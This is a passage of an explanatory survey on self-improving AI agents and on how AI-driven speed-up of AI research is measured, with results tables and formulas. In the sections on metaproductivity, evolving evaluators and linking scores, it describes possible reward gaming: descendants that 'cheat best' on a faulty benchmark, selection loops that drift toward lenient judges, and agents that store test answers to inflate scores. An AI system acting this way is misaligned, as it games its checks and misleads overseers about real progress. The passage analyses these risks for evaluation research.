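Wenyi Wang and colleagues ran their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always builds on the best agent so far. They then measured how well each system's guide to choosing parents correlated with the highest score among an agent's descendants:

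| Guide | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Present score, in SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Present score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Clade estimate, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's correlations are 0.51 and 0.87. Present scores, with a correlation of 0.29, account for only about 8% of the variation in later success.

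To avoid circularity, the clade estimate excludes the agent's own tests and the branch containing its best descendant. The comparison still favours the clade estimate, because that estimate uses the finished tree, including tests run after the search chose its parents. Each correlation also comes from a different system's tree, so the three guides were not compared on the same agents.

The next table shows what each system achieved with 800 tests, starting from the same agent:

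| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck. It also uses much less computing time, but some of that saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which any of the systems could do. The experiments cost about $5,000 in total.

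A longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the initial agent scored 34.8% and the final agent scored 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved one task fewer than the final agent (39.6%) with the same language model. The search therefore found a scaffold about as good as the human-designed one, but this doesn't establish that the clade estimate was the reason.

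### When the improvement procedure can change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people analyses past results and generates instructions for improving the agent. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) makes this procedure editable. A *hyperagent* is a single program that combines a task agent, which solves the tasks, with a meta agent, which modifies the program, including the meta agent's own code. Making the procedure editable matters most outside coding, because an agent that gets better at a task like writing poetry doesn't also get better at editing its own code.

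The team measures a meta agent's ability to improve other agents directly. It gives a meta agent a task agent A and lets it create up to k new agents from A and its descendants. Then

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of A

A validation set determines which new agent counts as best, and the test tasks stay hidden until the end. The meta agent stays fixed during the measurement so that it cannot raise its score by improving itself along the way.

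To see whether the ability transfers, the team first ran hyperagents on two kinds of task: predicting whether conferences would accept papers, and writing the reward functions that train a simulated robot. From each of five runs, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had gained the most, with gains many generations later counting for less. They moved these hyperagents to a new domain, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, and allowed 50 new agents:

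| Meta agent | Task agent | Median gain (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0 | 0 to 13 |
| Initial | Transferred | 10 | 0 to 56 |
| Transferred | Initial | 62 | 55 to 66 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 63 | 54 to 63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the first two domains gained nothing when transferred. The hyperagents had built tools for tracking scores across generations and a memory for storing conclusions. According to one stored note, generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and a successor should combine the two.

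However, the 63 points overstate the gain in skill. The initial task agent scored zero because it didn't give its grades in the required format, and fixing this reveals an ability the language model already had. This problem affects the robot tasks less, because the initial agent sometimes produced a working answer and scored 0.060. Hyperagents reached 0.372 there, compared with 0.213 when the initial meta agent made every change. This difference is better evidence that the meta agents had improved, although it comes from a domain they had trained on.

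It is also unclear whether the advantage lasts. In a longer trial on mathematics grading, with 200 rounds and editable meta agents, runs from transferred hyperagents reached 64.0% and runs from the initial agent reached 61.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred hyperagents may have had a head start without being able to reach a higher score in the end. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

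### Searching without a score

Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, remove the task score from the search altogether. Their agent improves itself by studying records of earlier attempts at self-improvement:

1. The agent receives an editable copy of its own code and the records of two earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, the actions and what went wrong.
2. It chooses a weakness to address, edits the copy and checks that the change works.
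3. The edited copy becomes the agent that carries out the next session.

Two lines of descent run side by side for ten generations and read each other's records. Instructions tell one line to develop new capabilities and the other to get better at changing its approach when something fails. Neither line sees a benchmark task or result. Only after the search ended did the team test the final agent of each line, without picking the best generation:

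| Benchmark and model family | Initial agent | Capability line | Adaptive line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, DeepSeek V4 | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek V4 | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

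SelfSearch cost $6.52 to run with the GPT models and $4.03 with the DeepSeek models. Two searches guided by test results cost between $7.53 and $12.35, and their best agents only tied with the best SelfSearch agents on SWE-bench Multilingual. The budgets weren't matched, so these results don't show which method is more efficient. SelfSearch's gains can't come from fitting the search to a benchmark, though, because the search didn't use one.

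To test whether the agents had become better at improving agents, the team also ran a search in which the initial agent did all the editing. In that search, the two lines averaged 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified with GPT and 83.8% with DeepSeek, compared with 76.2% and 86.7% for the full method. On 120 tasks, the differences are about 2 tasks per agent with GPT and 3.5 with DeepSeek. Yang and colleagues leave open how consistent the gains would be across independent searches.

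One of the new tools shows why a task score can miss metaproductivity. The GPT agents built a reader for the long records of earlier sessions and improved it over several generations. They used it to find and copy each other's changes, but never on the 269 benchmark tasks. A search guided by task scores would not have directly favored keeping it.

### Present gains that damage later learning

Choosing P over Q wastes an opportunity, but a change can also damage a system's ability to learn. A self-modifying agent accepts changes that raise its utility on the evidence it has, and these changes may widen the range of rules it can learn until it no longer has enough evidence to tell good rules from bad ones. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the *utility–learning tension*.

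For example, a learner might sort numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. Raising the polynomial's degree never makes the best fit to the existing examples worse. With 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any set of labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the learner will classify the next example correctly.

The *VC dimension* of a family of rules is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. The main theorem says that a self-modifying learner keeps its general guarantee of learning if and only if

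VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K

where G contains every rule in every family that the agent's own policy for accepting changes could ever lead it to. The guarantee is that some fixed number of examples is enough to come close to the best rule in G, with high probability and whatever the source of the data. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because a series of simple families can add up to an unlimited one.

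The proposed safeguard accepts a change only if it passes two tests. The error on separate validation data must fall by a set margin, τ, plus an allowance for chance. The new family must also lie within a limit fixed before anyone looks at that data. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits how many changes the system can accept. If the error starts at 40%, the lowest reachable error is 10% and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 30 changes.

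The theorem concerns worst-case learning from independent examples drawn from an unchanging source. A system that loses the guarantee may still learn well, as large neural networks often do without a useful guarantee of this kind. The proof that an agent will destroy its guarantee also assumes a utility function that directly rewards greater capacity.

Coding agents can easily satisfy a requirement that their capacity be finite, but this may mean little. With a fixed, deterministic language model and at most 100 kilobytes of editable code, an agent can reach only finitely many programs, and the VC dimension is at most about 800,000. SWE-bench Verified, by comparison, has 500 tasks. In practice, the size of the limit relative to the available data therefore matters more than whether the limit is finite. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends this concern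 to human correction, arguing that a finite amount of feedback may stop generalising if an agent can expand its capacity without constraint.

### What metaproductivity depends on

A version's metaproductivity depends on how many generations are counted. If P's line reached 65 in the next generation while Q's stayed at 60, P would become the better ancestor. Metaproductivity also depends on the remaining budget, which limits how many descendants a version can have. With no budget left, neither version will have any, so clade metaproductivity equals present performance, and P's is higher, at 50 to Q's 45. The search method also matters, because a version can have excellent descendants only if the search selects it as a parent.

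The value also depends on the language model, which stayed fixed during each of these searches. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that an agent with a fixed model and other fixed resources can't exceed what those resources make computable, even if it expands its archive and rewrites its improvement procedure. This limit is very loose, and it doesn't determine how quickly or efficiently a system can improve. A more immediate concern is that a new model may make an old advantage irrelevant, although some gains do carry over. When DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the agents that SelfSearch had developed with GPT-5.6, they solved 83.3% and 85.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 81.7% for the initial agent. This result shows that their task performance transferred, but it doesn't show whether their ability to produce better successors did.

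Estimating metaproductivity takes many tests. Creating five children for each of 20 versions and testing every child on 100 tasks would take 10,000 tests, more than the longest run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine used. If the children's true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each child's measured score has a standard error of 5 points, the average for one version's children has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the experiment couldn't reliably detect a 5-point advantage. It would also cover only one generation.

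Any fault in the score used for the descendants is also a fault in metaproductivity. If a benchmark rewards cheating, the ancestor with the highest metaproductivity may be the one whose descendants cheat best. Taking the highest score in a clade also favours large clades, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If every agent has a true success rate of 50% and attempts 100 tasks, the best score among five descendants will average about 56%, and the best among 50 about 61%.

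## Evaluators that change along with the system

One remedy for a faulty score in a search is to let the evaluator improve during the run too. Choosing between a fixed and a changing evaluator is difficult because they fail in opposite ways.

With a fixed evaluator, progress stops once the evaluator can no longer detect improvement. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) saw this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, where they evolved agents that write scientific papers and scored them with a fixed model reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the papers used to score the writer, so it could no longer tell a better writer from a worse one. Yet it agreed with human decisions on only about 78% of human-written papers.

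When the evaluator changes, scores from different times aren't comparable. If a writer's score rises from 6 to 8 after a new judge takes over, the writer may have improved or the new judge may be more lenient. Leniency is the more likely explanation if the system has any influence over the choice of judge. A loop that keeps whichever pair of writer and judge produces the highest score will tend towards a judge that gives everything full marks. Chen and colleagues describe self-improvement with changing criteria and no fixed external anchor as "divergent in principle".

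### One evaluator at a time

The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluator only at set moments and checks each change against fixed examples. It builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and also chooses parents by clade metaproductivity. Each version in its archive contains agents that do tasks, agents that evaluate, and a meta agent that can edit all of this code. For paper writing, the search works as follows:

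1. The program freezes one reviewer, which scores every writer for a whole period.
2. Meanwhile, the meta agents' edits also produce new reviewers, called challengers. The program tests these on an *anchor set*, a fixed set of examples with known answers. Here the examples are human-written papers and the answers are whether people accepted them.
3. At the end of the period, the program calculates a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy on the anchor set. The reviewer with the highest estimate takes over, and a tie keeps the old one.
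4. If the reviewer changes, the program erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the writers and their papers, and the new reviewer scores old papers again when the search returns to them.
5. The next period is twice as long.

The cautious estimate is a lower confidence bound. For a reviewer with S right and F wrong verdicts, it is

bound = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

where the Beta distribution describes how plausible each value of the true accuracy is, given those results. A challenger with 9 right verdicts out of 10 has a bound of about 64%. It loses to a reviewer with 40 out of 50, whose bound is about 69%, although its raw accuracy is 10 points higher.

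The rule for replacing a reviewer guards against thin evidence, but it doesn't require a significant difference. If both reviewers have judged the same 50 papers, a challenger with 41 correct verdicts replaces a reviewer with 40, even though a difference of one paper could easily be luck. The rule is weaker than Iacob and colleagues suggest in a post about the project, where they write that a challenger takes over only when they are fairly sure it is statistically better.

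In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents after a new reviewer took over correlated with the earlier ranking at 0.90 or more, so the new reviewer barely affected the search. When the old scores were erased, the correlation settled well below 1.

The lengthening periods limit how many evaluations are needed to rescore old work. With a budget of 12,288 evaluations, rescoring everything at the end of each period would take at most 24,576 more, compared with about 75 million if everything were rescored after each evaluation.

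### Results in coding

Iacob and colleagues also ran a similar search with frozen evaluators. On Polyglot, the Red Queen system needed 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than the frozen search to find its best agents. It combined the usual tests with an evolving code reviewer, which takes less compute to run. Its best agents solved 71.7% of 166 held-out tasks, compared with 69.9% for the frozen search. The difference is three tasks, so the reduction in tokens is the more interesting result.

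On DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, the scores were 82.1% and 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks out of the 28 held out. The Red Queen search also used more tokens to reach its best coder, 587 million compared with 429 million.

Better reviewing probably did not produce the DeepSWE result. The code reviewer changed eleven times, and the best coder appeared after only three of those changes. Every reviewer before the last accepted at least 81% of the patches (proposed code changes) that failed the benchmark's tests. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The last reviewer accepted 21% of the failing patches, but only 35% of the passing ones. Working on two roles may instead have produced the result by improving the code they share, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected shared code or both roles.

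### What a panel of model reviewers can show

Coders and reviewers have known answers to measure them against, so their scores can be compared across periods. The writers' scores can't, because each depends on the reviewer of its period. After the search, the team therefore had a fixed panel of four model reviewers judge 100 papers by each writer:

| Panel member | Writer from the frozen search | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Best Red Queen writer |
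|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt (Sakana) | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Published hyperagent | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the frozen search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

On average, the panel accepted the Red Queen writers' papers 1.78 and 1.86 times as often. One panel member came from the same search as these writers, but excluding it only lowers the ratios to about 1.64 and 1.70, so the writers' advantage isn't due to that judge alone.

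The panel can't show that the papers contain better research. Each writer receives the title and abstract of an existing paper and writes the rest. The recorded edits that produced the best writer concern prompts, length, formatting and error handling, and none adds a way to run experiments. All four reviewers run on the same language model, GPT-5.5, so they may miss the same problems. They differ in strictness, accepting between 5% and 86% of the best writer's papers. No human expert judged any of the papers.

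The comparison may also overstate the benefit of changing the evaluator. The frozen search apparently used the Sakana prompt as its reviewer, which accepts so few papers that it provides little feedback to guide the search. A more lenient fixed reviewer might have produced better results, at least until it accepted every paper.

Results on mathematical proofs were narrow and mixed. Three model graders marked proofs of 20 Olympiad problems from 0 to 7. At similar search cost, the Red Queen prover and the frozen search's prover both averaged 3.73. A longer search raised the Red Queen prover's average to 4.33, slightly above the 4.07 of a hand-built prover, but each average has a standard error of about 0.4. The hand-built prover earned full marks 55.0% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the Red Queen prover. Without the grader that evolved alongside the Red Queen prover, the two averages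 were 4.03 and 4.08.

### What the anchor can and cannot correct

The frozen search's best reviewer accepted 45% of human-written papers but 64% to 86% of machine-written ones, or 1.42 to 1.91 times as many. The anchor set couldn't correct this because it contains only human-written papers. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the machine-written papers that a displaced Red Queen reviewer had accepted, and rewarded its successors for rejecting them:

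score = ½ × accuracy on accepted human papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected human papers + ¼ × share of collected papers rejected

A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, the same as one that accepts everything, so the score doesn't reward indiscriminate rejection. The search selected a reviewer that accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of the Red Queen writers' papers, but agreement with human decisions fell from 84% to 80%.

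Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody checked this. If papers written without experiments are worse, the new reviewer is still too lenient towards them. If some of the collected papers deserved acceptance, the reward trained reviewers to reject good work.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor, which keeps the evaluator from drifting, also ties it to whatever the anchor can measure, and that a weak or biased anchor still allows drift. For example, if few of the human-written papers in the anchor set contain invented results, a reviewer could get worse at spotting them without losing any accuracy on that set. They suggest using the anchor only as a safeguard and adding further objectives, like the one above.

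Like any validation set, an anchor set becomes less reliable the more often the system uses it for selection. The team therefore measured final accuracy on 100 other papers. *Who Grades the Grader?* (2026), by Xing Zhang, Guanghui Wang and colleagues, takes the same precaution with a scoring method that evolves to agree with just ten reference items. It audits the method on a second anchor set that the search never reads. The audit is essential because, with ten items, the measured accuracy of a method that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of almost 13 percentage points.

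### Systems that set their own tasks

A test can also change by getting harder. In another experiment, Iacob and colleagues had agents write reward functions for training a robot to walk, and added larger obstacles as the search went on. They then tested the best agents on a different task, making the robot jump. All five searches with obstacles produced a jumping robot, compared with three of five without them. People planned these obstacles in advance, but some systems invent their own tasks.

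Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one language model both to set programming puzzles and to solve them. In one kind of puzzle, the model writes a program and an input, a Python interpreter runs the program, and the model must then predict the output. As the setter, the model earns

reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds

A puzzle that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns a reward of 0.75. Because harder puzzles earn more, the model's success rate on its own puzzles may stay low however much it improves. Zhao and colleagues instead report results on outside tests, where two 7-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics.

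Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, do without the interpreter. A Challenger writes mathematics questions and a Solver, which starts from the same model, answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the answer key. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger earns

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

before a deduction for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers agree, and the Solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten do.

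In *Absolute Zero*, answer keys are as reliable for hard puzzles as for easy ones, because the interpreter produces them by running the program. R-Zero's keys are likely to become less accurate as its questions get harder, because the Challenger targets questions on which the Solver is unsure, and a vote among uncertain answers is more often wrong. The filter removes the most doubtful cases, but it can't detect a wrong answer that half of the attempts share.

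Outside tests showed that the method worked for a while. These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, all measured by Huang and colleagues:

| Model | Before training | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, untrained Challenger | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 46.4 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.7 | 52.1 | 53.7 |

Training the Challenger accounts for most of the smaller model's gain but about a third of the larger model's. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) finds that a frozen task generator can compete with R-Zero in less than half the training time if the program selects tasks that suit the current solver.

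After more rounds, R-Zero's benchmark scores fell for every model size. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) peaked in the first round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three rounds. The decline would not have shown up in the loop's own figures, because the filter keeps the Solver's agreement with its answer key near one half whether the Solver is getting better or worse.

A few known answers may prevent a system's own labels from becoming less accurate as the system changes. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method that starts from a small set of easy problems with known answers and then labels other problems itself. Those labels became more accurate over three rounds, even though the problems became harder.

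Measuring whether self-set tasks get harder requires a fixed reference. *D²Evo* (2026), which presents a rival method, uses the untrained base model as that reference and reports that the difficulty of R-Zero's questions soon levelled off.

### Linking scores through shared questions

Exam boards have the same problem when they write a new test every year. If this year's average is lower, either the students are weaker or the questions are harder. One solution is to put some of the same questions in both years' tests. The two groups' scores on the shared questions show how much their ability differs, and the remaining difference in scores must come from the tests.

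A simple version uses a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, in which

odds of a right answer = ability / difficulty

A system's score can fall even though the system has improved a lot, if a harder test replaces the old one. Suppose version 10 solves 70% of an old test and version 20 solves 60% of a new one. On 200 questions given to both, version 10 solves 50% and version 20 solves 70%. If the questions within each set are about equally difficult, the odds of solving a shared question are 1 for version 10 and 2.33 for version 20, so version 20 has 2.33 times the ability. Version 10's odds on the old test were also 2.33, so version 20's would be 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, a score of about 84%. Version 10 would score about 39% on the new test.

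The calculation depends on the shared questions being as hard for version 20 as for version 10. Exam boards worry about leaked questions, and a system with stored memory can pass questions on to its successors. If version 20 were no more able than version 10 but had stored the answers to 40% of the shared questions, it would solve half of the remaining 60% and also score 70%. The method would show the same large improvement.

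The shared questions must also represent the whole test. If they cover only coding, a version that has improved only at coding will seem to have improved at everything. Rasch's model also assumes that the same questions are hard for every version. This assumption fails if, for example, a new tool makes only the database questions easier. Exam boards often drop shared questions whose relative difficulty has shifted, but doing that here could leave a real improvement out of the measurement.

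Both versions' answers to the shared questions must be marked the same way. When a judge model marks them, the old and new judges should therefore score the same set of answers, much as the Red Queen Gödel Machine tests every reviewer on the same anchor papers. With 200 shared questions, the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, but with 40 it would be about 11.

Exam boards need linking because students who sit two tests get tired or learn from the first. For software, rerunning the old version on the new test is more direct. Linking is therefore mainly useful when the old version can no longer run, for example because a company has withdrawn the language model it used.

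## Measures of how far AI speeds up its own development at AI companies

When the self-improving system is a whole company together with its models, nobody can rerun the old version for comparison. People therefore count the work that AI does, ask staff how much faster they have become, or measure how quickly the company's models improve. The last measure is the most direct, but many things besides AI can change the pace of improvement.

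### The share of the work that AI does

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared code base) in May 2026. This share is weak evidence of speed because it can be the same whether or not output has grown. If a team that used to write 100 lines a day now writes 20 and Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% but total output is unchanged. If the team still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 400, the share is also 80%, but output has grown fivefold.

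Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. According to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, the figure was 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. If Claude had written exactly 80% of the code at eight times the old volume, people would have been writing 1.6 times as much by hand as they used to. That seems unlikely, so Claude's real share was probably closer to 90%.

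Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. This index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index has the same weaknesses as other self-ratings. Even if the ratings were perfect, the index could rise without any research going faster. If people lead 100 projects, and Claude then leads 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have started, Claude's share rises to 26%, but the first 100 projects take as long as before.

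The writer Benjamin Todd has extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes this as one of several methods that give similar dates (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). But the forecast is about who will lead the research, not how fast it will progress.

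### From lines of code to research output

Kwa tries to estimate how writing eight times as much code affects a researcher's total output. He presents the result as his own opinion, which others at METR disagree with, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

The simplest version assumes that research output Y depends on code C and on everything else N, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

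Y = C^β · N^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. If N stays the same and the amount of code rises by a factor M, output rises by

U = M^β

Kwa calls U the *researcher uplift*. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, it is √8, or about 2.83. He chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. If coding used to take 30% of researchers' time, the uplift is 1.87, and if it took 70%, the uplift is 4.29. If coding took less than a third of their time, producing eight times as much code less than doubles a researcher's output.

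How well code can replace other kinds of research work turns out to matter much less. Kwa describes this with a number σ. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, like a left shoe without a right one. When it is high, code can stand in for other work. The general formulas are

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. Anthropic hasn't published g, but for any given σ, M = 8 allows only one value of it:

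| σ | Speed-up of an hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is similar whether σ is low or high. With a low σ, researchers move their time to the tasks that limit their progress, so they can produce eight times the code only if coding has become extremely fast. With a high σ, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code.

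This stability is partly a coincidence, because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), the value of M at which small changes in σ have no effect. Near σ = 1, raising σ by 0.1 changes the uplift by about 0.2% when M is 8 but by almost 4% when M is 20. If Anthropic's code volume keeps growing, the same calculation will become less reliable.

A more serious problem is that these formulas treat a line of code written today as worth as much as one from 2023, though AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 METR trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Kwa's rough central value is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. In a version of his model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code, this correction lowers the uplift from 2.33–2.66 to 1.84–2.08.

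Researchers may also use AI to produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa says people at METR have redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Some may enjoy coding with AI and do more of it than the research needs. If a company started to reward staff for merged lines, Goodhart's law would immediately apply to the count.

The result could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which seems reasonable if coding did take up half of researchers' time.

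Research also needs computing power, so faster researchers don't speed up a company's progress by the same factor. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

R&D speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

In the simple model, merging eight times as much code per person corresponds to an uplift of 2.83. With compute unchanged, that uplift would speed up research by a factor of 1.77. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of 3.52, which requires more than twelve times the old volume of code.

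### What staff report

In October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the gain they had claimed a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls.

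METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data that autumn, considers the polls very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's reasons are that staff put little effort into their answers and that a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. For example, suppose a project takes six days of work and four days of waiting for an experiment to run. If AI makes the work 12 times as fast, the work takes half a day, but the whole project takes four and a half days instead of ten, so it goes only about 2.2 times as fast.

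People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the summary of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

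In the trial, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but developers felt it had taken 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size can make a slowdown feel like a speedup, but correcting for it would only reduce a reported 12-fold speedup to 8-fold. The trial is therefore a good reason not to take the polls at face value, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic's staff have gained nothing. The developers also used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, and had only moderate experience with AI. Kwa thinks this inexperience partly explains why they misjudged their speed.

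Kwa reports that METR couldn't run a new trial with current tools because developers' preference for using AI had become too strong. Recruiting only people who don't mind working without AI wouldn't solve the problem, because it would probably leave out those who gain the most. METR instead surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who reported a gain of about 2 times. Developers' reluctance to give up AI is some evidence that it helps, though the developers in 2025 also liked tools that were slowing them down.

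METR's May 2026 review found that a staff survey Anthropic had used in its February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended fixing all of these problems. But even a well-designed survey would measure only what individuals believe about their own work, and someone would have to estimate the company's overall pace from those beliefs.

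### The pace at which the models improve

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, looks at the results of the research. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, the data they could see included test scores of unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, code volume, surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff.

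The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this type combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It can't simply average them, because models take different tests and the tests differ in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains a method for doing this with a related index of mathematics scores. The chance that a model answers question j correctly is

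P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

where θ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ describes how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Rasch's model for exams is the case in which aⱼ is the same for every question, with ability and difficulty on a logarithmic scale. A program finds the values that best fit all the results. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, which makes it comparable with the main index.

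On such a scale, whether progress is "twice as fast" depends on which steps count as equal. For a question with a = 1, raising the chance of success from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain in ability as raising it from 73% to 88%. This convention is sensible, but another scale could rank every model in the same order and still show a different change in the rate of progress.

The acceleration is the index's yearly rise since October 2025 divided by its yearly rise before then. Eric Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* gives an invented example in which the yearly rise doubles from 15 points to 30. METR estimates that Anthropic's acceleration is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In an Associated Press story carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR says Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks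 in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

METR's overall judgement, based on everything it saw, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which mainly covers the scatter of the scores. Thomas notes that the choice of method changes the estimate by more than the interval suggests. METR's staff disagreed about the conclusion.

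The result depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR later arrived at a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, from the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

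The baseline also matters. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity. It judged the curves mainly by how well they predicted the next six months of unseen data, which penalises curves that only fit the past. Three of the four measures had sped up, including the Epoch Capabilities Index. The change dates from 2024, and the best description of it was a pair of straight lines, one for older types of model and one for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast.

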